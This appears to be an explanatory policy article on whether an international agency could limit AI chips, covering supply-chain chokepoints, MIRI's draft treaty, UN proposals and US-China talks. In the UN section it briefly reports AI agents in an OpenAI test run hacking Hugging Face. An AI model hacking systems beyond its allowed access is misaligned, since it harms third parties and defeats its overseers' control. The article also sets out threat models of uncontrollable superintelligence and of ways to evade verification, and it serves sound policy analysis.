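# Could an international agency enforce limits on AI chips, and who would gain from them?

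## What an agency limiting AI chips would have to do

A proposed international agency for AI chips would cap the supply or use of the processors that the most advanced AI depends on. Its supporters fear that AI could become capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and that no country will slow down alone while its rivals continue. They want to limit chips because chips are the one ingredient of AI that governments can count and withhold. Critics doubt that an agency could make a powerful state keep its commitments. Some also suspect that a limit would mostly enrich the firms and countries that already control the supply.

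### Why frontier AI needs so many chips

An AI chip is a processor specialised for the huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions that AI models run on. The best-known is the H100, which the American company Nvidia released in 2022 at about $34,000, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Their developers need chips to train a model, which means adjusting its billions of internal numbers until it performs well, and then to run it for users. This processing is usually called compute, which can mean either the capacity or the total calculation.

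A handful of chips cannot train a large AI model in a practical amount of time. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act, one of the existing rules that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) examines, puts extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. An H100 chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format long standard for training. At that rate, one chip would need 10¹⁰ seconds, or more than 300 years, to reach the EU threshold. Ten thousand chips would need twelve days at the same rate, but perhaps a month in practice, because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data.

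The leading developers have far more than ten thousand. Because chips differ in power, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's top speed at 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's and multiplying the result by the number of chips (*AI Chip Sales*). A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives middle estimates, on this measure, of what each developer used at the end of 2025. OpenAI used about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Some of these estimates are uncertain, and the range for DeepMind runs from 1 million to 2.5 million. OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training and half to serve customers, so a ceiling on its chips would limit its products as well as its next model.

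Single sites have grown at the same pace. The largest data centre held about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and about 760,000 in May 2026. Epoch AI finds that this record has doubled every seven months. *How AI Chips Are Made*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites an estimate that larger numbers of chips account for only 40% of the growth in training compute, with better chips adding about 27% and longer runs about 33%. An agency that froze only the number of chips would leave more than half of that growth untouched, which is a good reason to write limits in H100-equivalents or FLOP.

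### Why chips are easier to control than data or algorithms

Algorithms and datasets are easy to copy and send, but chips are physical objects that somebody has to manufacture, ship, power and cool. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by a panel of scientists that does not state the UN's own position, gives five reasons to intervene on compute: it is necessary, detectable, excludable, quantifiable and concentrated. The first four reasons hold up well, though each has a weakness.

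Compute is necessary at the frontier, where training runs have roughly doubled in size every six months for a decade. But the compute needed to reach a given level of ability may fall as algorithms improve, and more people could then reach that level with fewer chips.

The largest data centres are the hardest to hide. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, needs as much electricity as the population of Seattle and a plot larger than 450 soccer fields. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* documented 13 large American sites using only satellite images, building permits and other open sources. But those sites held only about 15% of the world's AI compute in late 2025, and the rest was in places the project did not cover. Such gaps are one reason why Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International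 Agreements About AI Development*, advise governments to track chips from the factory onward instead of searching for secret data centres. They add that developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, so a violator may not need a giant building.

AI chips are "excludable", meaning that a supplier can refuse to supply them. Any enforcement scheme would depend mainly on this property, because it gives an agency something to withhold. The agency has the most leverage before the sale, since a buyer who already has the chips keeps them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that a developer who cannot buy chips may rent computing capacity in another country. Inspectors can measure quantity by counting chips and looking up their speed, although the H100-equivalent is based on specifications and real performance can differ.

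### The supply chain, stage by stage

Concentration, the last of the five properties, makes an agency a practical possibility. Several stages of chip production are chokepoints, each controlled by so few firms that closing it would stop the whole chain.

Production begins with design. Four American companies, Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, design most AI chips and leave the manufacturing to others. Huawei, the main Chinese designer, relies on a separate manufacturing chain. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

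The factories need lithography machines, which print the circuit pattern onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds machines that use it. One of these machines weighs 165 tons.

Fabrication is the step in which the processor is made on the wafer. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, which is the share that matters for an agency. Most of its plants are in Taiwan, and it is adding others in Arizona, Japan and Germany. Published figures for TSMC's share vary a lot because they measure different markets. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* gives it 75% of all contract chipmaking, including chips for phones and cars, with Samsung at 6% and the Chinese firm SMIC at 5%. IDC (2026) expects TSMC to have 44% of a wider market for the year.

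Stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive type of memory, sit beside the processor and feed it data. In late 2025, the supply of this memory was perhaps the tightest constraint on AI chip output. Three firms make nearly all of it, but their relative positions are shifting. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* shows SK Hynix's share falling 14 percentage points in the year to mid-2026, while Samsung's more than doubled.

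Advanced packaging then joins processor and memory on a single base. TSMC does this with a process called CoWoS. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states might police an AI agreement, reports that CoWoS has no alternative of similar scale or yield. TSMC is aiming for 125,000 CoWoS wafers a month, according to IDC.

Assemblers, led by Foxconn of Taiwan, build the finished chips into servers. Outlook Business' *Foxconn Eyes ‘High Double-Digit’ AI Server Growth; Focus on Production Capacity* (2026) reports that Foxconn's shipments of AI server racks could double this year. But this stage is not a chokepoint, because customers could presumably turn to rivals if Foxconn stopped. Wistron, another Taiwanese assembler, more than doubled its revenue in the year to early 2026, TVBS News reported.

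The servers end up in data centres, most of which belong to a few American companies. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest owners raised their combined share of the world's AI compute by eight percentage points in under two years. By location, 72% of the compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including Chinese-made chips.

| Stage | Leading firms | Home | Latest share | Source |
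|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia | United States | Over 66% of AI compute in use, end of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | 100% | Epoch AI |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | About 90% of the most advanced AI chips | UN Scientific Advisory Board |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix; Samsung; Micron | South Korea; South Korea; United States | 50%; 33%; 18% (rounded), second quarter of 2026 | Counterpoint Research |
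| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | No rival of comparable scale | Koopmanschap and Barten |
| Server assembly | Foxconn | Taiwan | Nearly 40% of AI servers, 2026 | Outlook Business |
| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | United States | 71% of AI compute, end of 2025 | Epoch AI |

No government controls the whole supply chain for AI chips. The United States dominates both ends of it, and the middle is in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Any of these countries could defeat a production limit by refusing to apply it, or impose a fairly effective one on its own.

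### Four tasks

Koopmanschap and Barten split an AI agreement into its rules, an institution that settles disputes and penalises violations, and the technical means of checking compliance. Deciding that a state has broken the rules is a different job from penalising it, so an agency would have four tasks: setting rules, checking compliance, ruling on disputes and violations, and imposing penalties.

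The agency would have to set the limits by choosing which chips count, what unit to measure them in, and how many units to allow. It would also have to keep revising that number. If frontier training runs double in size every six months, a limit set at the frontier today will be a sixteenth of the frontier's size in two years, and it will catch many developers whom nobody meant to regulate.

An agency limiting AI chips would have to verify that parties are keeping their commitments. A party is a state that has joined the agreement, and a non-party is one that has stayed out. Most schemes rely on monitored facilities, which are data centres whose owners have declared their chips and opened them to inspection. The agency would have to make sure that nobody uses the chips there for anything forbidden, that all new chips go to monitored facilities, and that no large stock of chips stays hidden.

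A body with recognised authority then has to rule on suspected breaches. Suppose a party declared 10,000 chips at a site and inspectors count 9,000. The party will say the missing 1,000 burned out, but they may have been hidden elsewhere. The inspectors have only found a discrepancy, and the ruling body has to decide which explanation is right.

Finally, the agency would have to punish breaches. Punishment is part of enforcement, which means either making penalties severe enough that parties comply or physically stopping a breach. The obvious penalty is cutting off new chips, which would hurt a state in proportion to how many it needs to import.

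One organisation does not have to do all four tasks. In nuclear arms control, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check compliance, the agency's Board of Governors decides whether a state is in non-compliance, and the UN Security Council decides on binding sanctions. A chip agency might be strong at verification but have no power to punish anyone, so it matters which tasks each proposal covers.

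### Four kinds of limit

A chip limit is an agreed maximum number of AI chips that anyone may make, sell, hold or use for a given purpose. Limits on these four activities work quite differently.

A limit on production would give each factory a quota, such as a fixed number of H100-equivalents a year. This is the easiest limit to check because there are so few factories, but it would not cover the chips that already exist, roughly 20 million by late 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that newly sold compute doubles every nine months. If that continues, the stock not covered by a production quota will roughly double for every nine months spent negotiating.

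Limits on sales determine who gets the chips. Export controls, the current example, are national laws that ban the sale of listed goods to foreign buyers or require a license for it. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has tightened and loosened the rules several times.

A limit on holding AI chips covers old chips as well as new ones. In the regime that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, for instance, every AI chip must sit in a monitored facility, so holding one anywhere else is a violation. The drawback is that the agency must find the chips that owners fail to declare.

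Limits on use let people own chips but restrict what they do with them. The EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold is a mild version, since crossing it triggers duties such as risk assessment, not a ban. An agency could use the same kind of threshold to cap training runs. It would then need to know what the chips are computing, which is hard to find out. Ansari points out that existing rules of this type all depend on developers' self-reported figures.

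Most proposals combine several of these. Of the eight Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a registry of chip locations and only two include a cap on production. So the literature leans toward tracking chips, and "limiting AI chips" does not have to mean making fewer of them.

### Who might act

No such agency exists as of December 2026. The international proposals that Ansari surveyed in April were still concepts or early negotiations. A call by national leaders in September has not yet produced a body with power over chips, and the United States rejects international control.

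People who want limits disagree about who should impose them. Some want a coalition led by the United States and China, the two countries furthest ahead in AI. Others want an agency under the United Nations, where states without an AI industry would have a say. A third group would leave control to the states that make the chips and the machines used to produce them, because those states could start without a world treaty. Opponents of all three proposals want no binding agency.

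Another objection, which applies to all these views, concerns who benefits. When a limit makes a good scarce, its price tends to rise, and the extra profit goes to whoever holds the good or is still allowed to sell it. Economists call this profit a rent, though "scarcity gain" is a plainer name. Based on current market shares, it would go first to Nvidia, TSMC, the three memory makers and the American companies that own most of the world's AI data centres.

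## The case for a coalition led by the United States and China

The most detailed plan for such a coalition comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit known for its warnings that advanced AI could cause human extinction. In November 2025, four MIRI researchers published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains the full text of a model treaty, with commentary. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train much more capable ones until researchers had learned to make them safe, which might take decades.

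### Why two states, and why everyone else

The case begins with Scher and colleagues' fear that a superintelligence would pursue goals its makers never intended, and that people could not stop it. An AI model's behaviour comes from training rather than line-by-line programming, and nobody can yet inspect a trained model well enough to know what goals it will pursue. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. In a 2023 survey, 38% of the AI researchers who responded saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at everything.

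If the United States alone stopped AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next-closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. A halt that left some countries out would therefore mostly change who built a superintelligence, which would endanger people everywhere regardless of where it was built.

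The halt must be global, and the United States and China matter because most frontier development happens in their territory and they have the means to bring in other countries. Members would get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while states that refused to join could face sanctions. Scher and colleagues believe that a coalition this powerful, if worried enough, could recruit other potential developers or suppress their projects.

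This last belief has the least support. Much of the draft follows the 1970 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear states down. But India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea left it and built them too. The world has survived those four failures, but on MIRI's reasoning a single failure here would be fatal. The draft's Article I therefore goes further than the NPT by requiring parties to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop outsiders. The coalition would also have leverage over outsiders because the chip supply chain is concentrated.

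### Who would decide

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. It starts with two members, the United States and China, and can admit others that have significant power or special leverage over AI. Scher and colleagues keep it small so that fewer governments have to agree when the rules need changing. The Council sets policy, funds the budget, approves challenge inspections (visits to a site that another party suspects) and appoints the head of the technical body. It decides by consensus. Other states may join its discussions by invitation but cannot vote, so critics could object that two powers would rule the rest.

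A Coalition Technical Body does the daily work of tracking chips, checking how their owners use them and deciding which research is too dangerous. Its Director-General can tighten a limit immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. This is sensible because any fixed limit goes out of date, but either founder can veto whatever the technical body does.

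The vetoes make the agreement easier to sign but harder to apply. Article III requires the Council to approve challenge inspections and to act by consensus, so either founder could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. To compensate, the draft leaves each founder free to check on the other with its own satellites and intelligence services. The American and Soviet governments did much the same under their missile treaties, with each side responsible for verifying the other's compliance.

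Taiwan is a difficulty because the agreement would have to cover its chip factories, but China would not accept it as a state party. Scher and colleagues point to a precedent in nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it has declared itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A similar arrangement could open TSMC's plants to chip inspectors.

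### What anyone could still train

Article IV limits the size of training runs.

| Total calculation in a training run | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval | Up to a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, and written approval from inspectors for both the United States and China | A week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars | More than two years |

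A developer in the middle band must show the technical body all its training code and data, and may use only techniques on an approved list. Inspectors for both the United States and China must be present at the site, and either side can refuse approval. An American company could therefore need a Chinese inspector's signature to train a model far smaller than its current products.

The ban would start at 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. Training DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of its time, took about three times that much, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit by mid-2025. Many of those are free to download, so the agreement could not stop people from using them. It would instead ban further training of older models if that training takes more than 10²³ FLOP.

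Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's abilities than the computation used to train it. But nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training, and once a dangerous model exists, governments also have to control everyone who runs it. So they chose a low limit on training computation, which they call a guess that negotiators should revise.

### Where the chips would have to be

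Ten thousand H100s working at full speed could pass the 10²⁴ limit in little more than a day. A limit on training would therefore be hard to enforce unless inspectors knew where the large groups of chips were. Article V requires any linked or co-located group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals.

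Each party has 120 days to find these chips, bring them into declared sites and submit a register of their type, number, location and serial numbers. It must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip counts as working until officials certify its destruction, so a party that blamed missing chips on burnout would have to produce the certificates.

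Large data centres would stay in place under their present owners. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a bigger site and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. If inspectors could not tell whether chips at a monitored site were training a forbidden model, the owner would have to switch them off. Scher and colleagues admit that clusters near the 16-chip threshold would be hard to find, and the evidence on verification bears on whether inspectors could find them at all.

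Better algorithms would erode both limits. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. If that continued for two years, a training run at the 10²⁴ limit could achieve what took nine times as much computation at the start. The 16-chip limit would have to drop below two chips to give the same protection, and would soon have to cover home computers.

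This is why Article VIII restricts research, which Scher and colleagues themselves describe as "normally a bad idea". The restrictions cover better ways to train general-purpose models, methods for spreading a training run over unmonitored sites, the design of faster or more efficient AI chips, and advances in chip manufacturing. The agreement would therefore slow the improvement of chips as well as their spread. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. The ban is probably the weakest part of the draft in practice, because ideas can't be tracked by serial number as chips can. The draft relies instead on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work to find out what perhaps tens of thousands of researchers are doing.

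### New chips and the machines that make them

Under Article VI, monitoring would begin when a factory fabricates a processor or its memory, and continue through testing, packaging and assembly until the finished chips are in a declared facility. A plant that inspectors cannot monitor must stop making AI chips. The Council may also cap the number of chips made each year, at a level that lets owners replace old chips and expand modestly, so that no party can build up a large surplus and then leave.

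When one party to the agreement sells AI chips to another, the technical body tracks the sale and is expected to approve it. Transfers of chipmaking equipment carry no presumption of approval. Each one, even between parties, needs the consent of the whole Council, which must weigh the risk that the buyer will divert the equipment or withdraw from the agreement.

Scher and colleagues treat chips and chip-making machines differently because a chip is typically in service for only a few years, while a factory can make new ones for many. Suppose a country joined, imported a full set of chip-making machines with its partners' approval, and then withdrew. It could make its own chips and would have no reason to fear being cut off, whereas if it had bought only chips, its advantage would fade as they aged.

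Since the Council acts by consensus, both founders would have a veto over the spread of chipmaking. The United States could keep the best lithography machines from China, and China could keep them from new plants in Arizona. The rule is formally the same for both, but China starts far behind in manufacturing and would have more to lose from a freeze, so it would need something substantial in return.

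States that don't join would get the worst terms under the draft. Sales of AI chips and chip-making equipment to them would be refused by default, and even ordinary advanced chips would need authorisation. They could still rent computing capacity in monitored data centres, unless the coalition decided to block that too. The hope is that access to chips will persuade most states to join.

### Penalties for those who continue

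Coalition members would first use export controls, backed by efforts against smuggling, and then diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans. If a dangerous project still continued, they could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt, slow or impede it, a phrase broad enough to include sabotage or military force. A dispute process is supposed to keep such action rare.

Because the chips would be in monitored facilities, other states would also know where a violator's chips were and could disable them. The draft also allows for remote off-switches once engineers can make them secure. Scher and colleagues considered going further and having states scrap the chips and dismantle the supply chain, after which a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because the world would lose the benefits of existing AI. As a result, any party that withdrew would still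 have working data centres, and the others would have much less time to react.

The ladder looks most convincing against a state that is weaker than the coalition and has to import its chips. It looks much less convincing if the violator is the United States or China.

### Getting there in stages, and at what cost

Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not exist. Appendix C of the draft therefore sets out a staged route. Governments would begin with confidence-building measures and make their AI activities more transparent to each other, then accept more demanding obligations as concern grows, and reach the full agreement last.

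Arms control has usually developed in steps. States agreed the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1956, the NPT came into force in 1970, and the first treaty to reduce American and Soviet strategic arsenals followed in 1991 after nine years of intermittent talks. Early agreements also left out activities that were hard to check, such as underground nuclear tests, which the 1963 test ban allowed. The search for chips could also proceed in steps, with sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents declared in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the next thirty, although a slower schedule would give cheats more time to hide things.

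This patience is in tension with the rest of the argument. Scher and colleagues warn that delay lets chips spread and algorithms improve, and that AI able to automate AI research would make monitoring much more invasive. In August 2025 they judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to do that. Models have advanced a great deal since, so the draft may already address an outdated version of the problem. A staged plan that took as long as nuclear arms control would come far too late by its supporters' own timetable.

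The coalition would require large sacrifices even if everything worked. Scher and colleagues concede that the world would miss out on useful AI, that industry and financial markets would suffer, and that inspections could leak sensitive information. The United States would also give up its technological lead. Scher and colleagues put its lead over the nearest Chinese developer at only about six months, but the American advantage in chips is much bigger, and giving it up would be a major concession.

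They also accept that governments could abuse the power to centralise chips and track researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, because a private company would probably build the first superintelligence and perhaps one to ten people would control it. This reply, like their answer to the other drawbacks, depends on superintelligence being fairly near and hard to control. A reader who thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in ten thousand will find it absurd to accept these drawbacks, but accepting them is much easier to defend if the chance is one in ten, provided that the agreement would work.

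### How far Washington and Beijing have come

The two governments started talking seriously about AI risk in 2026. Ahead of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said officials from both sides would meet in Shenzhen in November to discuss AI risks and an emergency hotline. The two sides hoped to find common ground on the main dangers, including runaway AI agents, according to 星島日報's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026).

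The summit produced two commitments. The first was a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" for exchanging views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the title does not mean that the two governments share MIRI's concern. The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), calls it a dialogue on artificial intelligence. The second commitment was a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

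The White House did not define an incident, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Chinese negotiators had run short of time and left the specifics for November, according to 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from a commentary account linked to Chinese state television. The post suggested that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens to a side that fails to report one. Agreeing on consequences for failing to report would have been a very small step toward enforcement.

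On 10 November, Bessent described a narrower agenda. The two sides expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and to discuss how to keep human judgment in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails, according to the same source. The dialogue involved no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). A week later, there was still no public word on who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

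Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The main result on AI was an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use it. Bessent told CNBC that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The same report contains nothing about progress on the incident channel or the exchange of testing methods. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement on safety management but gives no terms for it. By 28 November, neither government had explained how even the military understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

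A hotline and an exchange of testing methods would fit the first stage of MIRI's plan, since both build confidence without requiring much trust. The coalition's supporters can also fairly point out that the two governments have reached some agreement on AI despite competing so hard. But none of these steps limits chips or training runs, or lets inspectors into data centres.

The two countries are moving apart on chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. China can still buy Nvidia's H200 under license, but AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying that China has ordered few of them while it tries to build its own supply chain. If China no longer needed foreign chips, it would lose less by leaving the draft agreement.

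The United States has also been building a coalition without China. In the same week, it signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. 曾 (2026) reported in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* that Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning, asked about the agreement, objected to closed and exclusive "small circles" in AI. Beijing says it wants wider cooperation, which leaves some room for a joint agreement, though the statement does not commit it to anything.

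The larger obstacle may be in Washington. Stan reported that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He would presumably object to an agreement under which Chinese inspectors approve American training runs. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are the main unfinished business, and the United States has already asked the G20 not to govern AI.

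## The case for an agency under the United Nations

Under MIRI's draft, two governments would decide which data centres to inspect, and more than 190 others would have no vote. Supporters of a United Nations agency expect many of those others to refuse inspection. Foreign inspectors normally need a state's consent, and India or Brazil would have little reason to give it if the inspectors answered to the United States and China. An agency open to every state could offer each a say in the rules in return for access. Its supporters conclude that only such an agency has the legitimacy to inspect every country.

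### Why inspectors need legitimacy

An inspector in a data centre learns things that rivals want to know, such as how many chips a company has and how it connects them. The host will suspect spying if the inspector works for a competitor's government. Accusations of breaking the limits are also easier to dismiss when they come from a rival.

The history of arms control gives some support to the argument for a UN agency. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Treaties with many parties used inspectors from an institution 47% of the time, about ten times the rate for two-party treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues explain that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings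 as political, and that hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate. Mutual inspection among all 193 UN members would involve 18,528 pairs of states.

The claim that only a universal body could enforce limits on AI chips is too strong. More than half of the mechanisms in the larger treaties did not use institutional inspectors. Under the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, for example, 22 states (later 30) counted each other's tanks and aircraft. Most countries also have too few AI chips to need much inspection. Still, a universal body would probably gain access to more countries with less resentment.

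Supporters also want the agreement to benefit countries without an AI industry. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the usual model, began as a similar bargain in which it helps members with peaceful nuclear technology and checks that they do not divert it to weapons. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog about international law, argues that AI now needs its own institution just as nuclear technology did. According to the post, China was the first major power to formally propose one, in July 2025. The proposal shows that China supports the idea of an international AI body, but not that it would accept inspectors.

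### The call of September 2026

Heads of government took up the idea on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. That summer, AI agents in an OpenAI test run had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Finland and Norway led the launch of *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. The signatories make requests of three groups:

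- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by experts with enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI passes agreed thresholds of capability.

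The signatories use the cautious verb "explore", and of the four tasks that a chip agency would have, they mention setting rules and checking compliance but not ruling on violations or punishing them. They also do not propose limits on chips. Their thresholds are based on what a model can do, while those in MIRI's draft are based on the computation used to train it. An institution that verifies anything about frontier AI would probably end up counting chips, but the signatories have not agreed to that.

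The official list of signatories at launch has 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), a Finnish-language announcement from the President of the Republic of Finland, also gives 20 countries. Press reports give 21 or 22, perhaps because the call remains open to new signatories or because some writers counted leaders as countries.

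The United States and China did not sign. Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed either when Stanciuc (2026) reported on the list a day after the launch in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Taiwan and South Korea, which make most of the processors and memory, were also missing from the launch list. The Netherlands did sign, and it matters more to chip supply than the other 19 countries because ASML is based there. However, signing this text does not oblige the Dutch government to withhold any of ASML's lithography machines.

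Governments have since made more progress on testing than on the institution. On 9 November, governments and leading AI companies pledged in Paris to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents (Teige, *Finland's AI Safety Push*, 2026). Three days later, British and Norwegian ministers signed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), which promises closer dialogue on international AI governance but creates no legal obligations.

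### What company heads told the Security Council

Two days after the call, the UN Security Council heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which the agents had hacked. Amodei said that AI, if managed poorly, could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Altman told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and that governments answerable to their people should shape them. He also recalled that competing countries had cooperated before when a powerful technology appeared. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI researcher who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, called the dangers "real and imminent".

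According to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), the executives asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. These requests resemble the first two parts of the leaders' call. They would cost the companies far less than a limit on chips, so the session is weak evidence that the industry would accept such a limit.

Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, and a candidate for his post had already called for regulation like that of nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). But in the same week, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The United States can veto binding Security Council decisions, so the Council is unlikely to create an agency over American objections.

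Some people who share the fear of catastrophe do not want to wait for the UN. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, welcomed the week's speeches but asked every country to act immediately through its own laws. Aguirre's demands included licensing, liability, a halt to the most dangerous development, and barring companies that ignore safety rules from national markets. National laws would be quicker than a treaty, but they would leave each government worrying that its rivals had not passed any.

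### Proposals outside the UN

Canadian prime minister Mark Carney, who signed the call, has also proposed a "technology stability" body. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. The G20, a club of large economies, set up that board in 2009 after the financial crisis. The board is not based on a treaty and cannot bind its members. Finance ministries, central banks and regulators agree on standards there, write them into national law and review one another's progress. A similar body for AI could start quickly, since no parliament would have to ratify anything. But peer review works on members that mostly want to comply, which would not include a government hiding a large stock of chips.

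Britain did not sign the call, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the same week that it wanted to broker a global AI agreement during its coming G20 presidency, Stanciuc reported. Britain takes over from the United States, which has asked the G20 not to govern AI. The G20 includes the United States, China, Japan and South Korea, which are most of the states whose consent matters. It excludes Taiwan and most of the world's countries, so it has less of the legitimacy that the UN's supporters value. It would also need another body to carry out inspections.

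### How the International Atomic Energy Agency works

The IAEA is the most common model for a UN chip agency, although it is itself an independent organisation that reports to the UN. Its founding treaty, the Statute, came into force in 1957 and gives each part of the agency a separate job.

The IAEA's member states, about 180 in all, meet once a year in a General Conference, where each has one vote. They approve the budget and elect 22 of the 35 members of the Board of Governors. The outgoing Board picks the other 13 from the states most advanced in nuclear technology. The Board appoints a Director General for four years, with the Conference's approval, to run the staff and the inspections. A chip agency could divide its board seats in a similar way, because the United States, China, Taiwan's customers and the Netherlands would want a guaranteed voice, while Kenya or Moldova would want a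 chance of a seat. No member of the IAEA Board has a veto, whereas MIRI's draft gives one to each of its two founders.

The agency can inspect a country's nuclear plants only if the country has signed a safeguards agreement, which is separate from joining the agency. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every party without nuclear weapons to sign one that covers all its nuclear material. After inspectors discovered in 1991 that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme away from its declared sites, the agency wrote an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. More than 140 states have brought it into force, but it is voluntary.

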